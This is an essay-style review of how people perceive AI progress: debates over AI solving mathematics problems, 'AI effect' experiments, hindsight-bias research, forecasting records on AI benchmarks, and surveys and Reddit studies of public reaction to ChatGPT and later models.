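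Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration. According to *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), they accepted that language models could now solve major outstanding problems in many fields, but objected to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark, which they considered harmful to mathematics. In his October slides, *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) explained that solving problems was only ever a proxy for more valuable goals, and that the proxy worked while proofs were scarce but stopped working when they became abundant.

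In the 2026 declaration, the medallists were arguing about what mathematics is for. They didn't deny that the machines had solved hard problems, or that solving them took intelligence. The idea was also already in print, since the Fields medallist William Thurston argued in 1994 that mathematicians should aim to advance human understanding and not just to produce proofs. The declaration can still look like a change of standards made just after machines had met the old one, but people can have good reasons to change what they value after a machine succeeds, and they can do so without belittling the success.

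### What people think makes them human

Nearly everything above concerns experts and commentators, but the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested ordinary people, in experiments described in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023). They listed 20 human attributes. AI shares ten of these to some extent, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten, which included having a sense of humor, being moral and feeling love, seemed distinctively human. A survey of 200 people confirmed that most saw a small gap between humans and AI on the shared attributes and a large one on the others.

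About 800 people then read an article, half of them about the AI revolution and half about the remarkable qualities of trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctively human attributes. In another experiment, just telling people that AI was improving had the same result. Santoro and Monin called this the AI effect, borrowing the older name.

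Yet the experiments didn't find the AI effect in the older sense of the term. Santoro and Monin had expected people who read about AI to rate logic, language and the other shared attributes as less essential to being human. Those ratings didn't fall, while the ratings for love and morality rose. Santoro and Monin also asked about being human rather than being intelligent, and someone can consistently believe that calculation takes intelligence and that love matters more. The study is good evidence that news about AI changes how people describe humanity, but it doesn't directly support the claim that they stop thinking a task takes intelligence once a machine can do it.

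The participants answered before ChatGPT made language models familiar. Monin told Simmons that the effect was probably growing as news about AI kept coming. But in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, he and Santoro also asked whether people might get used to AI's advances and stop redefining humanity in response. Repeating the experiment today could test these opposing possibilities. No other team appears to have published a direct replication.

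Related research suggests that the direction of the change depends on the machine. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when machines showed social and emotional abilities, people saw them as having a more humanlike mind and then judged other people to be less human. When the machines had abilities incompatible with being human, the effect reversed. Santoro and Monin's list of things that machines lack included feelings. If people come to believe that chatbots have feelings, they may no longer be able to rely on love to set humans apart.

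### When ordinary software became AI

Since 2022 the opposite has mostly happened, with companies applying the "AI" label to products that would once have been sold without it. In 1990 Matsushita sold a washing machine that sensed how dirty the clothes were and adjusted the cycle, and advertised this as "fuzzy logic". Samsung now sells machines that do much the same under the name "Bespoke AI".

The practice of exaggerating the use of AI is older than ChatGPT. In 2019 the investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European start-ups classed as AI companies and, in about 40% of them, found no evidence that AI mattered to the product. Some exaggerations are illegal. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 in penalties after the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused them of making false claims about their use of AI.

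Bender thinks "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start. In her account, McCarthy and his colleagues needed a name that would unite the diverse problems in their 1950s grant proposal, appeal to the funder and set their work apart from the rival field of cybernetics. She argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People now apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, recommend films, match faces and generate text. She says the shared name creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn to do all these tasks.

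If she is right, there is no fact about whether a route planner or a washing machine is "really" AI. Part of the old complaint then fails, because researchers can't have lost a label unfairly if it never had a definite meaning. Her account also explains why the label shrank in the AI winters and spread after ChatGPT, since people used it when it helped them get money. Artzi, in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI*, agrees with a similar account of how "AI" displaced "machine learning", in which researchers didn't choose the change and it came from outside through funding programmes and publicity.

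But Bender also says that the systems called AI are all separate and purpose-built, which is less convincing for language models. A single model can translate, write programs and help to disprove a conjecture, without anyone building it for that conjecture. Her argument also doesn't settle whether people judge machines fairly, because people could still ask whether chess or conversation takes intelligence if nobody had ever coined the term "artificial intelligence".

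Labelling more products "AI" can make AI seem more ordinary than it is. Someone whose washing machine, toothbrush and spam filter are all advertised as using AI may reasonably conclude that AI is nothing special, and assume the same of a system that proves theorems. The term "AGI" might have distinguished such a system from everyday products, but people disagree about its meaning as well. Aguilera Briones points out that when Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 in 2023, critics largely agreed with them about what the model had done and disputed only whether it counted as a sign of AGI. The answer can be worth a lot of money. Under the contract that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI has reached AGI, and a panel of experts must verify any announcement that it has.

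## Hindsight bias and the feeling that AI advances were obvious

People can accept that a machine has done something intelligent and still feel that they saw it coming. Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to overestimate how foreseeable it was or how strongly they had expected it. It differs from personal amnesia because someone with hindsight bias may clearly remember how bad the early chatbots were but be wrong about what they expected to happen next. To detect the bias, researchers need to know what people thought before the outcome.

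### The British and the Gurkhas

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* in 1975. He had students read about 150 words on the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were fighting in their own mountains, and the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". The students then assigned probabilities adding up to 100% to four possible outcomes.

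One group didn't know how the war had ended. Each of the other four read an extra sentence presenting one of the outcomes as what had really happened, which was true for only one group, since the British won. These are the averages for 100 English-speaking students in Jerusalem, 20 to a group:

| Outcome | Students who didn't know the ending | Students who had read that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
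| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy patients. In all 24, people who read that an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. In a Hebrew-speaking class, students who had read that the British won rated the sentence about sharp reverses 5.78 out of 7 for relevance, while those who had read that the Gurkhas won rated it 4.11.

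Raising the estimate isn't necessarily a mistake, because an outcome is evidence. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, give the example of drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue, and putting each one back. The first four draws are two red and two blue, and the fifth is blue. The fifth draw should slightly raise the estimated chance of drawing blue, from 50% to 57% if every mix was equally likely at the start.

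The mistake is thinking one would have said 57% all along. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 new students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they hadn't known it. They still rated its probability 9.2 points higher than uninformed students had, only slightly less than the 10.8-point difference in the first experiment. In a third, 94 students guessed how uninformed students elsewhere had answered, and knowing the outcome raised their guesses by 8.7 points.

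Oddly, the war was the weakest case in the second experiment, and the overall result depended on the other stories. Students who were trying to ignore a British victory put its probability at 29.8%, against 29.4% from those who had never heard of one. Two of the war's other outcomes received lower estimates than expected. Fischhoff attributed this to chance.

### Remembering Nixon's trips

Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth ran a more direct test in 1972, using President Nixon's visits to Beijing in February and Moscow in May. They asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of 15 possible results of one of the trips, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the Americans and Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme. Between two weeks and several months later, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their estimates, or to give the number they would have chosen at the time if they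 couldn't remember. The students then marked which events they thought had happened.

When recalling their earlier estimates, about three-quarters of the students mostly overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. Only 57% mostly underestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had not happened, which is close to what chance would produce. The overestimation was more common after three to six months (84% of students) than after two weeks (67%).

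Forgetting alone might explain some of this. Someone who has no idea what number he wrote may choose one near the middle, which would raise a forgotten 10% whatever the outcome. But Fischhoff and Beyth fitted separate lines to the two kinds of event, with x as the original probability and y as the typical remembered one:

- for events the student believed had happened, y = 54 + 0.37x
- for events the student believed had not happened, y = 7 + 0.63x

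By these lines, a student who originally gave an event a 30% chance would remember giving it about 65% if it happened and 26% if it didn't. The numbers are rough, since some points on the lines rest on five judgements or fewer, but forgetting alone would not produce such a gap.

The students had been surprised more often than they remembered. They reported that 10% of the events to which they had originally given no chance had happened. When the researchers instead used the probabilities the students remembered giving, very few of the events rated below 30% had happened. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence thought these results matched its own experience, and noted that analysts rarely appear very surprised by events, or rarely allow themselves to. But an analyst who hides surprise to protect a reputation may remember the original forecast accurately, and an observer could not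 tell this from misremembering.

### Three ways to have known it all along

By the time of Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, more than 800 papers had discussed the subject. They divide the bias into three components, which people can have separately or together:

- Memory distortion ("I said it would happen"). A researcher who gave a milestone 10% remembers giving it 40%.
- Inevitability ("It had to happen"). Someone thinks that language models were bound to get good at mathematics once companies made them large enough, without claiming to have predicted it.
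- Foreseeability ("I knew it would happen"). Someone thinks that he personally could have told you so in 2020.

A dated forecast can expose the first of these. It is less effective against the second, because a person can concede that everyone was surprised and still think the result was inevitable and everyone was slow to see it. Roese and Vohs admit that there isn't yet much evidence on how separate the three are.

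They argue that past events seem inevitable because people make sense of the past by finding causes, and a good story makes the ending look like the only possible one. Stories with a single cause do this best, and one such story, "they just made the models bigger," is easy to tell about nearly any advance in AI since 2020. People thinking about the future can see that many causes might combine in many ways, but when they look back they tend to trace a single path to what happened.

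Self-esteem also matters, mainly for the feeling that an outcome was foreseeable. Bystanders such as sports fans and voters like to think they knew what would happen. People who were in charge of something that went wrong often insist that nobody could have foreseen it, which helps them avoid blame. So if an AI system caused serious harm, we might expect commentators to remember it as predictable and the company's managers to remember it as unforeseeable. Their accounts would be poor evidence of what anyone had expected.

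### How large it is, and what surprise does to it

The average effect of hindsight bias is modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's *The hindsight bias* (1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of only 0.17 between knowing an outcome and the probability people gave it, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues' *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (2004) combined 95 studies and found a similar average difference of 0.39 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.03. The effect was smaller for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions, so the lower end of the range is the safer guess for AI.

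Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also estimated what share of people would decide differently because of the bias. Their estimates ranged from zero to at most 27%, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's original work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three. In 2021, Chen and colleagues successfully repeated, with 890 people, the experiment in which people try to ignore what they know, and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Two attempts in 2024 and 2025, which also measured symptoms of depression, failed. The large replication and the 95 studies are strong evidence that the bias exists, but studies don't always find it.

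Ofir and Mazursky, in *Does a surprising outcome reinforce or reverse the hindsight bias?*, argue roughly that a strong feeling of surprise protects people from hindsight bias, because it makes them notice that the outcome was very different from what they had believed. Others have argued that surprise makes the bias worse. Pezzo's *Surprise, Defense, or Making Sense* (2003) offers a way to reconcile the two views. Surprised people look for an explanation. If they find one, they usually show more hindsight bias, and if they don't, the bias may shrink or reverse, so that the outcome seems even less foreseeable than it was.

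This fits what happened with the Jacobian conjecture, although nobody measured hindsight bias in that case. Claude Fable's counterexample seemed close to miraculous until mathematicians found the simple algebra behind it. If Pezzo is right, people who have followed the explanation are the most likely to feel that someone should have found the counterexample decades ago.

### What people wrote down about AI

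The experiments above were about wars, patients and presidents, so applying them to AI is an inference. If people misremember what they expected of Nixon, they probably also misremember what they expected of chatbots. Written forecasts can't prove that anyone has misremembered, but they can show, without relying on anyone's memory, how far from obvious an advance was beforehand.

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt started one such record in August 2021. He had professional forecasters predict the best score that any AI system would achieve on four tests, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. One test was MATH, a set of competition problems that his group had published, on which the best system then scored 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 30, 2022. The result, according to Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, was 50.3%, far out in the tail of their predictions.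 (Google's result came out on the very day of the deadline. One day later, and the forecasters would have looked much better.)

Steinhardt did no better. In 2021 he was surprised that the forecasters expected more than 50% even by 2025. He also paid Samotsvety, a well-regarded forecasting group, about $2,500 for a separate forecast, and they gave only about a one in four chance that the score would be above 50.3% as late as 2026. At least one person had told Steinhardt's group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what machines could do.

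A reader commenting on Steinhardt's post argued that the forecasters should have allowed for much higher scores because hardly anyone had tried to solve the problems yet, and that they should have given even a score of 80% more than a 5% chance. The argument is sensible, but the reader admitted to making it after the fact.

Written predictions can also correct the impressions of the people who collect them. In 2022 Steinhardt had the impression that AI researchers were even worse at predicting AI than professional forecasters were, though he had no written predictions from researchers to check. By the time of *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he had some, and the researchers seemed to be doing better than the forecasters. He suspected that his earlier impression came from casual hallway conversations, where nobody had tried very hard.

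By then he had written down his own forecast and the reasons for it. The MATH score reached 69.6% in June 2023, slightly below the middle of his range. He guessed that of the 18 points gained, 11 came from a bigger and better-trained model with more data, and 8 from training it on step-by-step solutions, with 1 point lost because it saw less specialised mathematics. Explaining the gain only by the bigger model would therefore leave out nearly half of it. He also found that he had forgotten to allow for future models having more training data. Without his notes, he might easily have believed that he had thought of it.

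#### The Mathematical Olympiad

The largest record comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 people made predictions on topics ranging from nuclear war to the price of hydrogen. Some were experts on particular subjects, and others were "superforecasters" with strong track records on general questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions that had known answers by 2025. Four of these questions concerned AI, and the table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

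| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the best-known mathematics contest for school students. The superforecasters had given this a one-in-43 chance. At least one participant in the forecasting had even seen Steinhardt's first results and taken them as a warning against underestimating progress.

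The errors about AI all went in the same direction, which makes it hard to argue that informed people found the progress obvious in 2022. These four misses shouldn't count as four separate failures, though, since a general speed-up in language models would produce all of them at once, and even good forecasters are sometimes caught out by unlikely events. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group's members typically beat a rule that assumed nothing would change.

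#### The mathematics of 2026

AI researchers have made equally inaccurate forecasts. The group AI Impacts has surveyed them several times since 2016, when their combined answers gave AI an even chance of writing a good high-school essay by 2026. Pupils were using ChatGPT to do their homework by the end of 2022. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the combined forecast was 22 years until AI had an even chance of proving theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals, and 27 years until it had an even chance of solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced its solution to one of those, Navier–Stokes, less than three years later.

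Surveys are an imperfect record of what people expected, because answers depend on the wording. In the same 2023 survey, respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116, although occupations are presumably made up of tasks. A researcher who held both views could later sincerely quote whichever forecast proved more accurate.

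#### Forecasts that were too fast

People sometimes overestimate technology too, and listing only the forecasts that progress overtook would be another form of hindsight bias. Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer predicted in 2016 that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years, and that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla started a small service in 2025. Both men had something to sell, so their forecasts aren't comparable with those of people who were being scored in a tournament. The experts who thought in 2017 that robotaxis would need many years gave no date, so their forecast can't be proved wrong and they can remember it as correct whatever happens.

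Forecasters with no stake in a technology can also overestimate how fast it will advance. In the 2022 tournament, experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines removed only 0.01 million.

More recent AI forecasts have missed in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median predictions for 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median prediction was 40% and the best score was 40.7%, so it is wrong to say now that nobody could have foreseen that result. Forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs (88%, against 80.9%), and too pessimistic about the cybersecurity test Cybench (62%,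 against 82%). Some of the forecasters who got Cybench wrong had judged by how hard the test looked instead of extending the trend in past scores.

### Ten forecasts, recorded and recalled

A faulty memory can make a forecaster think she predicted better than she did. Suppose that in 2022 she gave each of ten AI milestones a 10% chance of happening by 2025, and four of them happened. In 2026 she remembers giving those four 40% each and the other six 5% each.

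The Brier score is a standard measure of forecast error. It is the average squared difference between the probability given in each forecast and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better.

| | Recorded in 2022 | Recalled in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four that happened | 10%, error 0.81 | 40%, error 0.36 |
| Each of the six that didn't | 10%, error 0.01 | 5%, error 0.0025 |
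| Average over all ten | 0.33 | 0.15 |

Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would score 0.25. Our forecaster did worse than that but remembers doing much better. She also remembers telling the likely milestones from the unlikely ones, though she gave all ten the same probability. Relying on memory, she would see no reason to change how she thinks about AI, even though four times as many milestones were reached as she had expected.

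Fischhoff and Beyth point out that a person who gave an event a 30% chance, but remembers giving it 50%, may resolve to be better prepared the next time something looks 50% likely. The next such event will look 30% likely, as this one did, so he will be unprepared again.

Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might help. Roese and Vohs recommend asking people to explain how events could have turned out otherwise. They suggest two or three alternatives at most, since people who struggle to think of ten tend to conclude that the real outcome was inevitable. They call the method consistently effective, but Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it, so writing forecasts down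 beforehand looks more reliable.

The tournament's records would also allow a direct test of hindsight bias about AI. Researchers could ask the 169 participants to recall what chance they gave in 2022 to a gold medal by 2025, and what they forecast for hydrogen and carbon, where they proved too optimistic. If they remember being more hopeful about the medal than they were, and less hopeful about hydrogen, that would repeat the Nixon result. The participants are unusually practised at checking their own scores, so a small effect among them wouldn't rule out a larger one among other people, most of whom never recorded a forecast.

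## Public reaction to ChatGPT and its successors since 2022

Most people never recorded what they expected of AI, but there is plenty of evidence of how they have reacted since ChatGPT came out. OpenAI publishes user numbers, pollsters have repeatedly questioned Americans about AI, and researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of Reddit posts. Use has risen, but Americans also hear more about AI than they did in 2022, a slight majority think it is developing faster than they expected, and more of them are worried than before. If people had simply got used to AI, we might expect attention, surprise and worry to have faded as use rose.

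### Use

In August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's launch, its head, Nick Turley, said it was about to reach 700 million weekly users, up from 500 million at the end of March and four times as many as a year before (quoted in Willison, 2025). It had about 900 million by late February 2026, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026). CTV News reported that OpenAI passed a billion on July 31. On November 2 Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, put the figure at 1.2 billion, up 200 million in two months, in an interview summarised in IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

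| Date | Weekly users (millions) | Average monthly gain since the row above (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2025 | 500 | |
| Early August 2025 | 700 | About 50 |
| Late February 2026 | 900 | About 30 |
| End of July 2026 | 1,000 | About 20 |
| Early November 2026 | 1,200 | About 65 |

The monthly gains are rough because the company announces round numbers at times it chooses. Still, growth seems to have slowed for about a year and then picked up sharply in September and October 2026. Students going back to school may explain part of the jump. Public worry about AI surged at the same time, but it evidently didn't stop people from signing up.

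ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years, while Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion monthly users (The News in Data, *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*). A billion monthly users is an easier target than a billion weekly users, but ChatGPT launched when more than twice as many people were online. OpenAI had still hoped to reach a billion sooner, by the end of 2025 (The Next Web, *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late*, 2026).

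Surveys show that about half of American adults use generative AI. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) found that 54.6% of adults under 65 used it, ten percentage points more than a year earlier. Most of the growth was outside work, where use rose from 36.0% to 48.7%, while use at work rose from 33.3% to 37.4% (Quality Digest, 2025). *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults of all ages in February 2026, found that 44% used ChatGPT, up from 34% the year before. In the same survey, 49% used at least one chatbot, up from 33% in 2024, according to *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026). Pew changed the wording of its questions between surveys, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain.

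About half of American adults used chatbots a little over three years after ChatGPT's launch, whereas it took nine years from the opening of the Web for half of them to get online. As with the internet, the length of time depends heavily on the starting date, and counted from ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, chatbots took about sixty years to reach half of adults.

Quality Digest describes generative AI as far ahead of personal computers and the early internet at the same stage of adoption. But the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*, which covers workplaces, says only that people are adopting it as rapidly as they adopted personal computers in the 1980s. Both comparisons can be right, because chatbots have spread faster in private life than at work. Chatbots are also free to try, while a computer in the 1980s could cost more than a thousand dollars.

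Far fewer people use AI tools every day than use them at all. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts adoption at 62% in May 2026, but only a quarter of those users, or about 15% of everyone surveyed, used the tools daily. Gottfried and colleagues found a higher rate of daily use, about a quarter of all adults. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that daily personal use grew quickly in 2025, from 14% in April to 21% in November, while the share who never used AI fell from 51% to 38%.

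In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, six in ten people who didn't use chatbots cited lack of interest as a major reason, while fewer than a third cited not knowing how to use them. About seven in ten non-users thought they were unlikely to use one in the next twelve months, and only 5% thought it highly likely.

#### The case that adoption has been ordinary

Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, argues that people have adopted generative AI in a way that is "totally normal, and boring even." Vinsel, who studies how people use technology, was speaking to historians unsure what to do about AI. He draws on decades of sociology to describe the usual process. People hear about a new tool, and hype leads some of them to try it. A few enthusiasts show everyone else what it can do, and the others copy whatever seems to work and forget the rest. Most people wait until a tool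 is easy to use and its value is obvious. When an employer imposes a tool, Vinsel counts the managers as the adopters.

The survey figures mostly support him, since many people have tried chatbots, fewer use them daily, and a large group sees no point in them. His remark that most people don't rush to adopt new technologies fits less well with a product that half the adult population used within about three years, though trying a free website takes little commitment. His account is also hard to disprove, because fast and slow adoption both fit the idea that people use what they find useful. It therefore doesn't show whether the speed of adoption is ordinary.

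Vinsel's account also describes people learning about a tool that stays more or less the same. ChatGPT has kept changing, so someone who worked out in 2023 what it was good for has had to work it out again several times.

### Three years of r/ChatGPT

Gottfried and colleagues report that about half of American adults had heard a lot about AI by February 2026, up from 26% in 2022. When asked what technology came to mind first, about three in ten people named chatbots and only about one in ten named robots or science fiction. But people can hear a lot about something that no longer surprises them, so it also helps to look at what they choose to say.

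A Reddit user created the forum r/ChatGPT the day after ChatGPT's launch. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), Dai, Garcia and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, analysed 137,154 posts that 89,346 people wrote there between December 2022 and November 2025. They left out deleted posts and those with fewer than ten words or fewer than two comments.

The researchers derived the topics from the posts themselves. They converted each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then trained a sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, to learn 128 features and describe each post with only four of them. A language model wrote a description of each feature, such as "requests for help". The researchers dropped 42 features that were vague or rare, or that concerned images or product launches, and used the language model to identify which posts matched the other 86.

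For each topic, they then fitted a line to its share of posts over time. The line could bend only on the dates of twelve major model releases:

share(t) = β₀ + Σ γⱼ max(0, t − τⱼ)

Here τⱼ is the date of release j, and γⱼ is how much the slope changes on that date. If γⱼ is zero, the trend continued unchanged. The researchers repeated the fit on 100 random resamplings of the posts and accepted a change in slope only if it appeared in at least half of them. The method can show that a trend changed around the time of a release, but not that the release caused the change. The fitted slope can change only on release dates, so a change with another cause would also show up at a nearby release.

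#### From questions to complaints

The clearest signs of normalization are in the 5,568 requests for help and the 2,446 posts that used the word "bot" or "chatbot".

| Kind of post | January 2023 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| *Requests for help* | | |
| How to use ChatGPT, or asking for guidance | 61% | 26% |
| ChatGPT not working as expected | 17% | 32% |
| Making or editing images | 0% | 6% |
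| None of these | 22% | 37% |
| *Posts mentioning a "bot" or "chatbot"* | | |
| Building or improving chatbots | 17% | 9% |
| Psychological effects of chatbots | 1% | 24% |

Dai and colleagues think users went from asking open questions about how to use ChatGPT to having firm expectations that it sometimes failed to meet. Attitudes to driverless cars changed in the same way in San Francisco, where people now complain about holiday traffic. The fall in how-to questions is too large to be chance. The rise in complaints as a share of all requests is weaker evidence, because a fall in one kind of request raises the share of the others. Excluding how-to questions, complaints were 44% of requests in January 2023 and 43% in November 2025, so the figures don't show that complaints became more common relative to other kinds of requests.

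Questions about basics such as logging in also became rarer, while posts about organising a long chat history became more common. Fewer people compared ChatGPT to Google search or called it a bot. Users posted less about using it for programming or for running games of *Dungeons & Dragons*. Speculation about what AI would be able to do fell substantially, as did discussion of how language models represent knowledge. Dai and colleagues conclude that users had begun to take future improvements for granted and cared more that ChatGPT worked than what it was. They call this the domestication of ChatGPT.

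#### Attachment

Yet posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support, and posts about feeling attached to it, both started to rise around May 13, 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. The team's monitoring method could have detected the rise by October 2024. Among posts about ChatGPT's positive effect on someone's life, the share about mental health rose from 14% before GPT-4o to 41% afterwards.

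Of the 2,253 posts about therapy and 2,926 about companionship, only 364 were about both. A fifth of the therapy posts included a personal story of being helped, compared with about 5% of the companionship posts. People who wrote about companionship were more likely to give ChatGPT a name, wonder whether it was sentient, and complain that it had recently got worse.

So the forum's users lost interest in ChatGPT as a curiosity while some of them were becoming emotionally involved with it. A single measure of how remarkable people find AI would not have shown that they had got used to one aspect of ChatGPT but still found another worth writing about.

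### Why posts are a poor measure of surprise

Dai and colleagues note that posts reflect what users think is worth posting about. Earlier research suggests that people post when something seems new to them or when they feel strongly about it. When a topic fades, either the novelty or the feeling may have gone, and the number of posts can't show which. The study of tweets about unusual weather avoided a similar problem by measuring mood separately. The Berkeley researchers had no separate measure of how ChatGPT affected people who had stopped posting about it.

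People may also have stopped asking on Reddit how to use ChatGPT because they could ask a colleague or ChatGPT itself. Dai and colleagues point out that programmers may have moved to more specialised forums. People who like to speculate about the future could have done the same. Either change would make a topic fade on r/ChatGPT even if people were still just as curious about it.

Shares can mislead too. Suppose a forum gets 50 posts a day, and 10 of them speculate about the future. If it grows to 200 posts a day and 20 of them speculate, the number of speculative posts has doubled, but their share has fallen from 20% to 10%.

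The researchers also did not follow individuals over time. The average user in the data wrote only one and a half posts in three years, so most of the people posting in 2025 were not those who had posted in 2023. Early users were presumably more fascinated by AI than later ones, and if so, the tone of the forum would have changed even if no one's attitude did. Reddit users are also younger, more educated and more often male than the general population. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT became an ordinary topic on its largest fan forum, but weaker evidence about how people's attitudes changed.

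### More experience, less enthusiasm

Surveys collect answers directly from people, including those who never post anything. For *From Novelty to Normalisation* (2026), Gerard, Macleod and colleagues ran a survey at Ulster University in Northern Ireland every February from 2024 to 2026. They report a total of 1,665 answers from students, doctoral researchers and teaching staff. Another 358 came from non-teaching staff. Each person rated a list of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers recruited a new sample each year, although people could take part again, so they too tracked a population rather than individuals.

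Over the two years, agreement with "I have experience using ChatGPT or other text generation tools" rose by 0.39 points among students, 0.58 among doctoral researchers, 0.75 among teaching staff and 0.87 among non-teaching staff. Staff caught up with students on this measure, and by 2026 teaching staff reported more experience than students did, although Gerard and colleagues emphasise a widening gap between students and staff.

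People reported using AI more, but in most groups their plans to use it barely changed and stayed near the middle of the scale. The researchers take this to mean that AI became part of academic routine without people really deciding that it should.

Between 2025 and 2026, the students' agreement that AI has value in education fell by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and their agreement that education uses it for good and helpful reasons fell by 0.26. These drops are small, but they go against the idea that familiarity brings approval. Every year, nearly half of all respondents strongly disagreed that they would trust AI to mark students' work. It is unclear whether students came to favour restrictions on AI in coursework, because the paper reports a rise in support in its results section and a fall in its discussion.

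*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Swiss survey that happened to span ChatGPT's launch. The researchers asked 1,514 people in early 2022 and another 1,488 in the summer of 2023 how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions, including who gets a loan, who gets a job interview and which prisoners to release.

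| Average across the seven decisions | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI decision "not acceptable at all" | 24% | 30% |
| AI decision "definitely acceptable" | 13% | 10% |
| Only a human should decide | 18% | 26% |
| AI should decide alone | 8% | 7% |

By the second survey, 96% had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it. Views stayed fairly stable among the most educated people but became more critical among those with less education. Women became significantly less accepting in five of the seven cases, while men did in only one.

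Baumann and colleagues say only that the boom is associated with the fall, since other things also happened in those 17 months and there was no unaffected country for comparison. The questions also weren't about chatbots. The researchers defined AI as software that learns from data, and gave examples such as Siri and facial recognition. If ChatGPT caused the change, it made people warier of very different kinds of AI, such as software that assesses loans. The second survey came only eight months after the launch, so it can't show whether the wariness lasted.

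### When expectations outrun a release

People's expectations can run ahead of a technology when they come from demonstrations, rumours and the promises of executives. The model of a moving baseline described earlier doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that expectations always trail behind the technology and that every improvement comes as a mild surprise. If a machine goes from level 10 to level 12 when its users were expecting 20, they will be disappointed even though it has improved.

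*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) examined how users reacted when companies released new models. The researchers collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums, dated October 2022 to December 2025. They used language models to identify which AI system each post mentioned and classify the post as positive, negative or neutral about it. They compared posts from equal periods before and after each release. When they checked the models' judgements against 150 posts labelled by people, the agreement was good (0.82, where 1 is perfect).

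| Release | Change in positive posts (percentage points) | Change in negative posts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 |
| Grok 3 | +4.2 | +8.0 |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 |

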